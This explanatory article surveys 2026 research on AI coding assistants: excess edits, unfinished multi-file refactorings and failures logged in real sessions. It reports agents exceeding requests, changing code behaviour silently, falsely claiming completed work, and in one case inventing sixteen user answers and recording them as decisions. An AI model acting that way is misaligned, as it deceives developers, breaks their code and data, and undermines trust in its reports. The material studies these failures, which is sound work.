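Suppose a buggy function in the tracker has 100 tokens, and the reference repair replaces one of them, so *d*(*G*, *C*) = 1/100 = 0.01. A model that replaces only that token has an excess of 0. Another model replaces the token and adds a 25-token check for empty input. Its version has 125 tokens and differs from the buggy one by 26 tokens, so *d*(*M*, *C*) = 26/125 = 0.208, and its excess is 0.198. The average excess across the 50 model settings in the study was almost the same, at 0.195.

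The reference repair isn't always the smallest possible. In a later part of the study, 8.5% of correct repairs changed fewer tokens than the reference. A large excess doesn't always mean unnecessary edits either. One annotator read 100 working repairs with a high excess and found unnecessary edits in 79, but judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes and four to be unclear.

Still, the measure agrees well with developers' judgement. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. In 94.8% of the pairs where a majority found one repair easier to review, that repair had the smaller excess.

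### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

One function had an off-by-one error that a single-line change fixed. To fix the same error, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Its new code validated the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve, and it passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. The researchers gave the same input to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines per model ranged from 2 to 60, so the bug didn't require a large rewrite.

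The table shows six of the models, all with reasoning turned on, and the average over all 50 settings. The last two columns give the results when the researchers also asked the model to preserve the original code.

| Model | Functions repaired | Excess | Repaired, told to preserve code | Excess, told to preserve code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.097 | 87.8% | 0.048 |
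| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 77.0% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |
| All 50 settings | 81.5% | 0.195 | 83.7% | 0.131 |

Without the extra instruction, GPT-5.5 repaired fewer functions than Opus 4.7, and its excess was four times as large. A model can therefore be more accurate with less excess editing. Newer releases don't always edit less. The excess fell from 0.438 for GPT-5 to 0.299 for GPT-5.5, but it was slightly higher for Opus 4.7 than for Opus 4.6, which scored 0.060.

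Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label what the unnecessary code did in 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. Each repair could receive several labels. Broad checks or fallbacks were added in 64.2% of the repairs, 63.2% solved the whole task again in a different way, and 23.6% added extra features, such as labels and legends on a plot.

The most worrying group is the 34.7% in which the model changed the function's return value or side effects, such as writing a file. For example, one function was supposed to write each measurement of processor use on its own line. GPT-5.5 fixed the injected bugs but saved all the measurements as a single JSON list. The tests passed, but any program that read the file line by line could now fail. The 34.7% is a rough figure, because models that independently labelled a sample of repairs agreed less about this category than about the others.

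The amount of over-editing also varied with the type of bug. Average excess was highest (0.353) for errors in slices, which are expressions such as `x[a:b]` that take part of a list. Errors in list positions (0.244) and sort order (0.239) came next. The models repaired 87.4% of the slice errors, the highest rate among the six types with the most over-editing, so difficulty doesn't explain why slices had the most excess.

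Zhu and colleagues suggest that such bugs are ambiguous. A wrong boundary may look like a missing check for short lists, so the model adds one. They didn't test this explanation. Slice errors were also rare, with only three among the 568 bugs in the main set. This comparison used a larger set with several variants of each function, but the figure for slices may still come from a handful of functions.

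### Does it help to ask for less?

Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the end of the request lowered the excess in all 50 settings and cut the average from 0.195 to 0.131. The average repair rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the smaller edits didn't reduce correctness. A user fixing a local bug has little reason to leave the clause out.

However, it left about two-thirds of the excess in place. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), no leading model got above 72% precision, even when told to debug minimally. Zhu and colleagues may also have encouraged additions by asking models to "complete" the function as well as fix it. A user who writes only "fix this bug" might see less over-editing to begin with.

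A stricter instruction can work better. When Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, was told to edit at most three lines, its excess fell from 0.123 to 0.024, and the model repaired about as many functions as before. But users often don't know how many lines a correct change needs. A three-line limit would prevent the assistant from renaming `amount` in fourteen places.

Instructions appeared less effective in a study of 28 systems that fix real problems in open-source projects. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) found that systems that explicitly told the model to keep changes small produced patches (sets of changes) averaging 209% larger than the developers' own, compared with 191% larger for systems without that instruction. But the systems differed in many other ways, and some teams may have added the instruction because their system was over-editing. Zhu and colleagues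 changed only the one clause, so their result is better evidence of what the instruction does, at least in short functions.

More reasoning didn't consistently help. Without the instruction to preserve code, it slightly reduced the excess for most of the models Zhu and colleagues compared, but not for Opus 4.7. With the instruction, it helped Grok 4.3 but made DeepSeek V3.2 worse. Larger models weren't consistently better either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 0.127 at 32 billion.

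### Training a model to edit less

Zhu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make minimal repairs. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate reference repairs. In *reinforcement learning*, it wrote its own repairs and received a reward for each. A repair that failed the tests scored −0.2, and one that passed scored 0.1 minus its excess. A working repair with an excess of 0.4 therefore scored −0.3, lower than a failed repair.

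After supervised fine-tuning, the model repaired 93.2% of functions with familiar types of bug but only 45.8% of those with unfamiliar types. Its score on a general coding test also fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. Reinforcement learning worked better overall, with the model repairing 80.2% of functions with familiar types of bug and 78.2% of those with unfamiliar types. Its average excess on the unfamiliar types was 0.050. Its general coding score was 33.2%, slightly higher than before training.

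Developers commonly train coding models by rewarding them only when the program passes its tests, which doesn't penalize unnecessary edits to working code as long as the tests still pass. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models this way and measured precision as the share of edited lines that the repair needed. Precision fell in all three models, from 49.8% to 43.2% in the largest. The total number of edited lines fell slightly in the two smaller models, so the evidence that this training made edits less precise is stronger than the evidence that it made them longer.

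One remedy is to penalise long edits. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) proposed doing so once a model repairs enough programs correctly. In Zhan and colleagues' comparison, this penalty greatly shortened edits, but two of the three models repaired fewer programs than with the tests-only reward. Zhan and colleagues instead rewarded edits that tests had confirmed were necessary. This raised the largest model's precision to 79.2%, and the model repaired 79.3% of the programs, compared with 76.3% under the tests-only reward.

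OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repaired more programs (86.1%), but its precision was only 61.5%. The comparison favors the trained model because its training included the same kind of single-line bug.

Zhan and colleagues also asked models to fix programs that had no bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol changed 52% of them, and 9.3% of the programs it returned failed their tests. Some changes were to be expected because the request implied that there was a bug, but users also report bugs that don't exist. If the owner of the tracker misreads a bank statement and reports a correct total as wrong, the assistant may break the code that calculated it.

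### When a larger change is justified

Zhu and colleagues' main study covers only local repairs. They deliberately left out new features and *refactoring* (reorganising code without changing what it does), both of which can require widespread changes. Even in a bug fix, a user may welcome some additions. For example, a check for malformed lines in a bank statement could prevent a crash, and a new test could catch a later regression.

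*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined larger changes, using 6,728 successful fixes by 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in Python projects. The median model changed 14% fewer lines of code, excluding tests, than the original developer. The paper also reports that the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines overall, but this figure is misleading because it includes the agents' tests and not the developers'.

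To find unneeded code, the researchers undid each block of changed lines separately and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. On average, about 11% of the blocks in an agent's fix were unneeded, compared with 14% in a developer's. The figure was 10% for Opus 5.5 and 11% for GPT-6 Astra, but between 21% and 24% for three Gemini Flash models.

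Code can be useful even if no test requires it, so Goel and colleagues added a second check. They also counted a block as needed if removing it undid some behaviour that the developer's fix shared. The unneeded share then fell to 7.5% for agents and 3.0% for developers. This check favours developers, because their code is compared with their own fix. The two groups differ by only a few percentage points under either check, and which group appears to over-edit more depends on the check.

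These results make over-editing look like a smaller problem for current agents than the 60-line fix suggests. But the results may be too favourable, because the study includes only successful fixes and the models may have seen the developers' published solutions during training.

Many of the extra edits were also useful. About 61% of them were tests, which Goel and colleagues evaluated by injecting small bugs into the repaired code. The agents' new tests caught 68.1% of these bugs. New or strengthened tests caught 22.7% of the bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed.

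Unrequested changes to the program itself are riskier. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a request to add one option to a tool that writes tables. An agent working alone made a 24-line change that passed the hidden tests. In a second version of the system, a reviewing model generated a question about what would happen if the user called a `read()` function separately. The agent then made a 32-line change that added that function, removed an existing setting and failed the tests. This is a single example, but it shows how a reasonable question about a case nobody mentioned can lead an agent to do more than was asked and break the code.

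An assistant can remove some of the unneeded code afterwards. Goel and colleagues asked models to justify each part of their own changes and drop the rest. About 66% of the code the models dropped was unneeded, but they found only 36% of the unneeded code, and the deletions broke 1.8% of the fixes. Undoing every block that the agent's tests and the project's existing tests didn't require removed 67% of the unneeded code but broke 11% of the fixes. For most users, asking the assistant to review its own diff is probably the safer choice.

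### Editing another model's code

A user who switches assistants part-way through a project asks one model to edit code that another wrote. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this leads to larger edits. Five models each wrote their own versions of functions from open-source Rust projects. Every model then made the requested changes to every version.

The four open-weight models changed their own code less than another model's in 14 of 16 comparisons. In one case, Olmo3 7B renamed a variable in Qwen3.5's code from `tmp_dir` to `td`, although the task didn't call for it. The fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, didn't consistently change its own code less.

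The researchers scored each edit on a scale from 0, for the smallest edit any of the five models made on that task, to 1, for the largest. Qwen3.5 averaged 0.24 on its own code and between 0.27 and 0.38 on the other models' code. Only seven of the 16 differences were statistically significant. Some of the difference may also come from the tasks, because the models didn't all succeed in writing the same functions. Qwen3.5 contributed 603 editing tasks and Olmo3 7B only 79. The study didn't include the largest commercial models, and Haiku's result is a reason not to assume they behave the same way.

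Zhong and colleagues tried to make the edits of Olmo3 7B smaller, because that model made the largest edits. A detailed instruction listing what to leave alone had no consistent effect. Reinforcement learning with a reward for small, working edits lowered the model's average score on Qwen3.5's code from 0.54 to 0.20, and the share of edits that passed every test rose from 16.9% to 19.1%. But the trained model returned the code unchanged in about a fifth of all tasks. When a task required it to use a new name throughout a function, it often kept the old one.

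## Do assistants make every change a request requires?

An assistant can avoid over-editing and still leave a change unfinished, as Zhong and colleagues' trained model did when it introduced new names. An assistant could do the same when renaming `amount` to `cost` in the expense tracker.

### How one change spreads

If an assistant changes what a function expects or returns, it usually has to change the function's *callers* (the code that uses it) too. If the assistant moves the function to another file, every file that *imports* the function (loads it by name from its old location) needs the new location. Tests that use the function need the same updates, and configuration files and documentation may also mention it.

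In some languages, such as Java, a *compiler* translates the whole program before it runs and reports any line that refers to something that doesn't exist. If an assistant misses a caller in one of these languages, it gets an error message with the line number. Python doesn't check for this in advance, so the tracker would start normally and crash only when it reached the line that still uses `amount`. A text search for `amount` would find that line sooner.

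Neither method finds everything. Suppose the tracker's help page contains the sentence "the sum is in the third column". If the assistant reorders the columns, that sentence becomes false, but a compiler doesn't check help pages and a search for `amount` won't match it. If an assistant adds an optional setting to a function, the compiler also won't flag old callers that ought to use it, because they are still valid code without it.

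Some required changes follow only from a team's habits. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 features to build for the iPhone app of XiaoHongShu, a Chinese social media company. The most common problem, behind 54% of the failures, was a missing *feature flag*, a switch that lets a company turn on a new feature for some users before others. An app can work without the flag, so unless the request mentions it, an agent can learn that one is needed only from how the team built earlier features. The tests searched the text of each diff and never ran the app, so they may have missed flags written in an unexpected form.

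### Changes across many files

Most research on refactoring with language models doesn't show whether the models finish changes that span many files. Martinez, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that models struggle with complex refactoring and often miss part of what developers ask for. But their search ended in September 2025, many of the studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and most dealt with changes to a single method or class. The evidence for some of the good results is also weak. The review cites a study with 100% accuracy at renaming, but that study covered one Java program, and the review elsewhere attributes the figure to repairs to a different kind of code.

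*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger changes, using 170 refactorings from the histories of 70 projects in seven programming languages. One comes from Betaflight, flight-control software for drones. A field called `motorPwmProtocol` stored the signal type for every kind of motor, although its name suggested only PWM. The developers renamed this field and others like it in a change that touched 62 files, including the motor drivers, the command line, the flight recorder and a file that tells the compiler what to build.

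The developers had changed an average of 11.5 files per task, not counting tests. The best model, GPT-5.2, passed all the tests in 41.2% of tasks with one harness and 21.8% with a simpler one, so the results depend on the harness as well as the model.

The researchers compared how many files the developers changed with how many two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, changed. The distributions were close up to about five files, then separated. About 90% of the developers' changes involved at most 20 files, while about 90% of the models' changes involved at most ten. Roughly 30% of the developers' changes involved more than ten files, compared with 10% of the models', so in at least 20% of tasks the developer must have changed more than ten files when the model didn't.

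An agent may change fewer files because it found a more compact solution, not because it missed some. But Shi and colleagues also found that agents often edited the core files correctly and stopped before they reached outlying callers, configuration, documentation and test data. They don't say how often each kind of omission occurred. Outdated documentation wouldn't normally make a test fail, so it probably explains few of the failures.

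Failed attempts took more steps than successful ones, so agents didn't stop early for lack of time. Some agents repeatedly made an edit, saw a test fail and undid the edit, without extending the change to new files.

Tian and colleagues similarly found that success fell from 18% for features that required one or two files to 2% for those requiring seven or more. Features that touch many files also tend to be harder in other ways, so missed files may not explain the whole drop. Both studies used models from before mid-2026.

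### Two failed changes, file by file

Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues (2026), in *RefactorPlatform*, describe a failed change to Ansible, a tool for managing servers. The request was to move some core helper functions into a new file called `utils.py`. The change had three parts:

- **The new file.** The agent created `utils.py` and moved the functions there.
- **The production code.** Nine places imported the functions from their old location. The agent updated all nine.
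- **The tests.** Some test files still contained assignments that matched the old arrangement. The agent didn't check them.

Two of the task's 12 tests failed. The agent had done most of the work and evidently looked for code that used the functions, but it treated the tests as separate from the program.

In a task from Django, a framework for building websites, the agent made only some of the required changes. It had to add an optional setting called `log` to the function `get_resolver` and pass the setting on wherever the program needed it. The agent changed the function correctly but didn't search the rest of the project, so it missed two places that call the function. Those calls were still valid Python because the setting was optional, but they didn't pass it on, so two of the three tests failed. A search for the function's name would probably have found both calls.

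These runs belong to an audit of 414 failures. Of those, 112 came from RefactorBench, a set of 100 Python tasks that each require changes to two to 31 files. In 27.7% of the 112, the agent made part of the change but missed one or two files. In another 23.2%, an import was missing or a reference broke after code moved. Ben Amor and colleagues add these together and conclude that in 50.9% of the RefactorBench failures, the agent edited one place correctly but didn't update the code that depended on it. That figure may be slightly too high, because a missing import can also be a mistake inside the new file. Even so, incomplete changes were at least as common as incorrect behaviour, which accounted for 26.8%.

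The other 302 failures came from Java tasks, and in 73.5% of them the code didn't compile. When the researchers sent the compiler's error messages back to GPT-5 mini, its success rate rose from 20% (15 of 75 tasks) to 85% (28 of 33). The two groups differed in size and perhaps in difficulty, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain. The model could evidently repair most of the missed references once the compiler had flagged them.

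Similar feedback helped much less in Python. On RefactorBench, an automatic error checker raised the success rate of another model, Qwen3.6-flash, by only two to five percentage points. The gain may be smaller because a checker can detect fewer broken links in Python, but the models and tasks also differed.

The user can supply some of the missing information. Without the error checker, Qwen3.6-flash completed 71% of the tasks when the request explained what to change, where and how, 59% when it gave only the what and where, and 44% when it described the change vaguely. Compared with having no search tool, the same model did better with one that divided the code into whole functions and classes, and worse with one that divided it at arbitrary points. All of these models were mid-priced, and each result comes from a single run.

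### Files touched and code left behind

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) measured completeness more directly in 70 refactoring tasks, by checking whether the agent changed every file that the reference solution changed. The leading models did so more often than the weaker ones, but in a meaningful share of tasks even the best missed places that used the old code.

This is a rough measure of completeness. An agent that changes two of the three uses of `amount` in the tracker's storage module has touched the file but not finished the change. The measure can also understate completeness, because a valid solution with a different design may not need every file in *F*.

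Success fell as the reference solutions grew longer, then rose slightly for those above 571 lines. Many of the longest changes were mass renames, in which the agent could make the same edit everywhere. So the number of edits may matter less than how much they differ. Renaming `amount` in a hundred places could be easier than changing how six modules share data.

An agent may also fail to remove the code it replaces. In a task from k6, a tool that tests how websites handle heavy traffic, the program ran a script in two steps, `SetMain` and `RunMain`. The request was to replace them with one method, `RunSourceData`, and delete `SetMain` and two fields that stored its data. Claude Opus 4.7 added the new method, deleted the old code and updated the call in `bundle.go`. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left both old methods and both fields in place. Its new method also reran the script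 on every call instead of reusing the earlier result, and it failed a test for this in all three attempts.

Without that second mistake, Sonnet's change might have passed the tests, because unused code doesn't alter what a program does. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore also had a language model grade each change against a checklist written by experts, which included whether the agent had removed obsolete code. On tests alone, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the refactorings. When the checklist also counted, the best result was 48.6%, by Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. The grader, Opus 4.5, was also a Claude model, but it agreed closely with human graders on a sample of 200 items.

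On a subset of 30 refactoring tasks in the study, each Opus release did better than the last, from Opus 4.1 in August 2025 to Opus 4.7 in April 2026.

### When the change crosses repositories

A *repository* holds the code and history of one project. Companies often keep related programs in separate repositories, so a single feature may require changes to several. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 120 such tasks. Most required changes to two repositories, and the rest to three.

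The table shows the outcomes of each configuration's 120 attempts, with counts calculated from the published percentages. "Overlooked" means the agent made no substantive change to a required repository because it hadn't recognised the need for one. "Left undone" means it recognised the need but didn't make the change.

| Model and harness | Solved | Overlooked | Left undone | Changed every repository, but failed |
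|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 51 | 26 | 2 | 41 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, Claude Code | 45 | 16 | 4 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 42 | 20 | 5 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Code | 39 | 25 | 1 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 32 | 27 | 7 | 54 |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 24 | 29 | 9 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Code | 13 | 40 | 56 | 11 |

In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol left at least one required repository without a substantive change in 28 of the 120 tasks (23%). For most configurations, however, the largest group of failures was tasks in which the agent had changed every required repository. Better searching alone wouldn't fix all of these failures, because many of the changes were wrong.

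The last column also includes changes that were incomplete within a repository. Sentry, a service that reports errors in running programs, has Python and Ruby libraries that add labels to messages sent between programs. One task was to stop these libraries from overwriting labels that were already there. The agent fixed Ruby's shared code for web requests and two parts of the Python library that also handle web requests, and its tests passed in both libraries. But it didn't change the Python library's code for Celery, a system for running background jobs, so messages sent through Celery still lost their existing labels.

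In another Sentry task, the request covered the Go, Python and Ruby libraries (SDKs), but GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, "The target is the Go SDK". Its code passed all 14 tests of the new behaviour in Go and none of the 35 in the other two languages. When the researchers gave it the same request in three separate runs, each with access to one library, it completed the change in all three.

Wang and colleagues made this comparison for 89 tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol could see all the repositories, it left 20 that needed a fix unchanged, and separate runs fixed 12 of them. It changed another 53 without fixing them, and separate runs fixed only five of those. This suggests that the agent could often do the work it had omitted. But a separate run also gives the agent a strong hint, because with only one repository it has little reason to think that the change belongs elsewhere.

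Separate runs, in which the agent worked on one repository at a time, solved fewer tasks overall than joint runs (36.0% against 40.4%) and used about three times as many model requests. They completed more of the bug fixes (44.8% against 34.5%) but fewer of the new features (31.7% against 43.3%). For new features, the agent sometimes needed to read the related code to make the parts fit together.

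### Do people do any better?

Human developers overlook files too. *The Construction of an Empirical Dataset of Incomplete Software Changes* (Ramadhanty, Pârtachi and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,428 cases from 17 open-source Apache Software Foundation projects in which developers had recorded which earlier change caused a bug. The researchers counted a file as overlooked if it existed at the time of the original change and the later fix changed it but the original change didn't.

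By this definition, 45.7% of the original changes were incomplete. Of these, 49.5% missed one file and 89.4% missed five or fewer. In RefactorBench's largest group of failures, agents also tended to miss only one or two files.

Every change in the sample had caused a bug, so the 45.7% isn't the share of all human changes that are incomplete. Developers had also recorded the cause for only 2.58% of closed bug reports. Some of the "overlooked" files may not have needed changing in the first place, for example if a developer fixed the bug somewhere else or added a new test to an existing file.

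The project's history could have helped with many of these omissions. A *co-change rule* uses past commits to predict which files belong together. Its *confidence* is the share of commits changing file *A* that also changed file *B*:

confidence(*A* → *B*) = commits that changed both / commits that changed *A*

If 20 past commits changed the tracker's parser and 15 of those also changed the storage module, the rule "parser → storage" has a confidence of 75%. A tool could then remind a developer who changes only the parser about the storage module. Such rules don't depend on names or imports, so they can connect a program to its build files or documentation.

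Co-change rules could identify 69.7% of the overlooked files, but often ranked them far down a long list of suggestions. When a single commit had caused the bug, the first 20 suggestions included at least one overlooked file in only about 39% of cases.

These results count against the idea that only language models make incomplete changes, but they don't show whether models do so more often than people. The benchmarks can't show this either, because they are built around the developers' accepted changes, so the developers would score 100% by definition. None of these studies made a fair comparison, which would give people and agents the same requests and examine their first attempts before anyone had reviewed them.

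Agents may nevertheless be able to make better use of the rules than developers. A developer who receives 20 suggestions after every edit will probably start to ignore them, whereas an agent can easily open all 20 files. Ramadhanty and colleagues tested the rules only on past human changes, so it is still unknown whether the rules would make agents' changes more complete.

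## How often do these failures appear in real work?

Most tests so far used tasks that researchers designed or selected, often to be difficult. They show that an assistant can drop a preference or miss a caller, but not how often this happens on an ordinary project. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, draws on 96 sources that describe sessions losing direction, for example because the model forgot earlier instructions or repeated corrections brought the user no closer to the goal. These sources establish that such sessions occur, but not how common they are.

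Recordings of real sessions can supply numbers, though the numbers depend heavily on what researchers count as a failure.

### What users objected to in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is based on sessions collected from 1,639 public repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. Some developers used code editors with a built-in assistant, such as Cursor, and others used command-line agents, such as Claude Code. Most of the logs don't record which model the developer used.

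The researchers had GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in turn eight may refer to an instruction in turn three. It looked for *episodes*, meaning times when the agent departed from the developer's instructions or intentions and the developer objected. For each episode, GPT-5.4 had to quote the messages that showed the problem.

This produced 29,896 candidates, many of them wrong. In some, GPT-5.4 flagged something the developer had accepted. In others, it flagged the agent for skipping a step that may have taken place outside the log. In a second pass, GPT-5.4 checked each candidate against its quotations and kept 16,118 (53.9%). Two experts reviewed 200 of these and accepted 93%. The researchers also checked 30 sessions for missed episodes and rated coverage 1.77 out of 2 on average, so the method seems to have found most of the objections visible in the logs.

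The table shows the forms the episodes took. One episode can have several forms, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Editors | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated a stated constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
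| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The most common failure matches the controlled tests, in which agents often broke preferences they had been given. In one episode, a developer wanted a minimal database change to let one column be empty, and the agent turned it into a full migration workflow. In 44.10% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer's intention, the request had left something important unspecified. For example, a developer asked "could we paginate?" and got a page that loaded more items as the user scrolled, with no button for the next page.

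In a typical misreport, a developer asked the agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer tried the feature, and it failed because the database lacked a column.

These categories only partly match the demands of refinement. "Did more than the developer asked" includes over-editing, but it also includes a case where a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format and the assistant changed the layout instead of explaining it. Regressions and incomplete changes have no separate category. They could appear as faulty code, broken constraints or misreports, so the study can't show how common they are.

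Doing too much may also bother developers more than its 10.20% share implies. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 51% gave "changed more than requested" as a reason for intervening in an agent's work. The two figures are compatible because a developer can have experienced this at some point even if it accounts for few of their complaints.

### Why these shares are not error rates

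An episode enters the data only if the developer objected in writing. If the expense tracker's storage module loses a field, no episode is recorded when the owner doesn't notice, or notices and fixes the line in an editor without comment. Tang and colleagues point out that people are more likely to fix small coding errors this way than broken constraints. Constraint violations may therefore rank first in the table partly because developers are more likely to complain about them.

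The same selection affects the data on how problems were resolved. Only 9.33% of the episodes had a visible resolution. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The agent corrected itself in 2.99%, and the developer took over in the rest. These figures can't show how often agents fix their mistakes unprompted, because if an agent breaks a test and repairs it before the developer objects, the mistake never becomes an episode. Problems without a visible resolution may also have been solved, since developers report failures more readily than they confirm successes.

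In most episodes (90.50%), the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 1,372 episodes damaged the code or something outside it, and GPT-5.4 rated 11 of these as hard to reverse. In one of the 11, an agent repeatedly changed a login system in ways that, according to the developer, destroyed user data. These counts are rough, because GPT-5.4's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of a sample.

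Transluce, an AI research organisation, counted one kind of failure, misreporting, without relying on objections. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, it used a language model to compare what agents told their users with what the agents' tools had shown. The model flagged a misreport as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences. Transluce found severe misreports in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat dataset and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions of its own.

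Tang and colleagues' 22.58% is a share of episodes, so comparing the two figures requires converting it to a share of sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 misreports, which would affect at most 18% of sessions if each occurred in a different one. The samples and methods differ, but the figures are consistent with many ordinary false claims that something works and few severe ones.

One of the severe cases in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* involved an agent that had to interview the user about their preferences for a planned feature and save the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled. Its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice each time and saved the choices as the user's decisions. When it presented a summary, the user asked where the answers had come from.

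### Fewer objections, but a different mix

From February 2025 to April 2026, the trend line that Tang and colleagues fitted fell by about 12 episodes per 100 user messages. Agents probably did improve, but the way developers worked also changed. Command-line sessions, concentrated in the later months, had 5.1 episodes per 100 user messages, compared with 13.2 in editors. The shift from editors to the command line would have lowered the overall rate even if neither kind of agent had improved.

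Constraint violations and misreports grew as a share of the episodes, while the shares of faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach shrank. A problem's share can grow even as the problem becomes less frequent. Suppose the owner used to raise 20 objections per 100 messages to the tracker's assistant, six of them about broken constraints, and now raises ten, five of them about broken constraints. The share about broken constraints has risen from 30% to 50%, but their number has fallen from six to five.

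To check whether the switch to the command line could explain the new mix, Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately. The share of constraint violations rose significantly in both. The share of misreports also rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant on its own. The evidence for a shift towards constraint violations is therefore stronger than the evidence for a shift towards misreports, and the growth of command-line work could explain some of the rise in misreports.

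The researchers suggest that training may reward code that passes tests more than it rewards obeying a developer's constraints or reporting honestly. Their data end in April 2026, so they can't show whether the trend has continued with the models of late 2026.

Failures also tended to cluster. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository also had an episode 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Unresolved problems may carry over. But some projects are harder than others, and some developers complain more, which would produce the same pattern.

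### Pushback in half of all turns

Baumann and colleagues classified individual messages instead of episodes. The developers in their dataset installed a tool that logs their work with coding agents and chose to publish the logs. The September 2026 revision contains almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back against its work in 50.2% of turns.

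That is far more than the five episodes per 100 messages that Tang and colleagues found on the command line. Differences between the sessions can't be the main reason, because about 70% of their command-line sessions came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, in which users pushed back after 39% of turns, even without counting interruptions. The definitions differ much more, since Tang and colleagues treated several complaints about one problem as a single episode and dropped doubtful cases.

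Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, counted every message that corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Their "corrections" include changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". If the owner of the tracker gets the CSV report they asked for and then writes "actually, let's use JSON instead", the message counts as pushback even though the agent did nothing wrong. The language model that sorted the messages also made mistakes, and agreed with human annotators about whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 cases.

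The 50.2% is therefore best read as a measure of how much users steer. In the first release, from April 2026, users pushed back most often, after 75% of turns, in a group of requests about the visible parts of an application. This fits the idea that people discover some preferences only when they see a result, but agents may also be worse at judging how a page looks.

Few users seem to have changed their overall goal. Baumann and colleagues gave each session one user type, based on the user's dominant behaviour. The most common was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and makes precise corrections to how the agent carries it out. In the April release, "mind changers" made up 5% of sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code and 10% of the others. Changed specifications are probably more common than this, because a user who made ten small corrections and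 replaced one requirement could still count as a nitpicker.

### Most sessions still succeeded

Despite all this steering, 87.5% of sessions in the revised dataset scored at least 50 out of 100 for success. The two results are compatible because a language model rated the sessions and gave particular weight to how they ended. A session could score high even if the user corrected the agent five times before getting what they wanted.

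However, 50 is a low bar. Under the scoring guide, a session rated between 50 and 69 made meaningful progress but has a significant part unfinished or a known defect. The sample also favours successful sessions, because logs enter the dataset when developers commit them with their code. If a developer throws away all of the agent's work, the session is usually missing from the dataset.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by collecting 635,886 public runs of agents on GitHub's servers, including failed ones, without asking developers to opt in. Nearly all the runs used one product, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, and the researchers have not yet measured how often the runs succeeded or users objected.

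Measured success rates depend heavily on how success is defined. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Among users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task, 91% to 92% of sessions were at least partly successful, as judged by a language model. But only 28% to 33% met a stricter standard, which required full success and hard evidence such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit approval. For novices, the figures were 77% and 15%. The strict standard understates success, because many satisfied users leave without running a test or expressing approval. The looser standard includes sessions that did only part of what the user wanted.

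### Did more code survive because agents improved?

Another way to judge the agents is by how much of their code developers keep. Baumann and colleagues replayed each agent's edits in order, marked the lines it had written and compared them with the developer's commit. In the September revision, 59.4% of agent-written code survived, up from 44.3% in April.

Survival is an imperfect sign of quality in either release. If the owner of the tracker switches from CSV to JSON before committing, correct CSV code counts as lost. So does a useful function that a developer moves to another file. Bad code may also survive because developers never read it.

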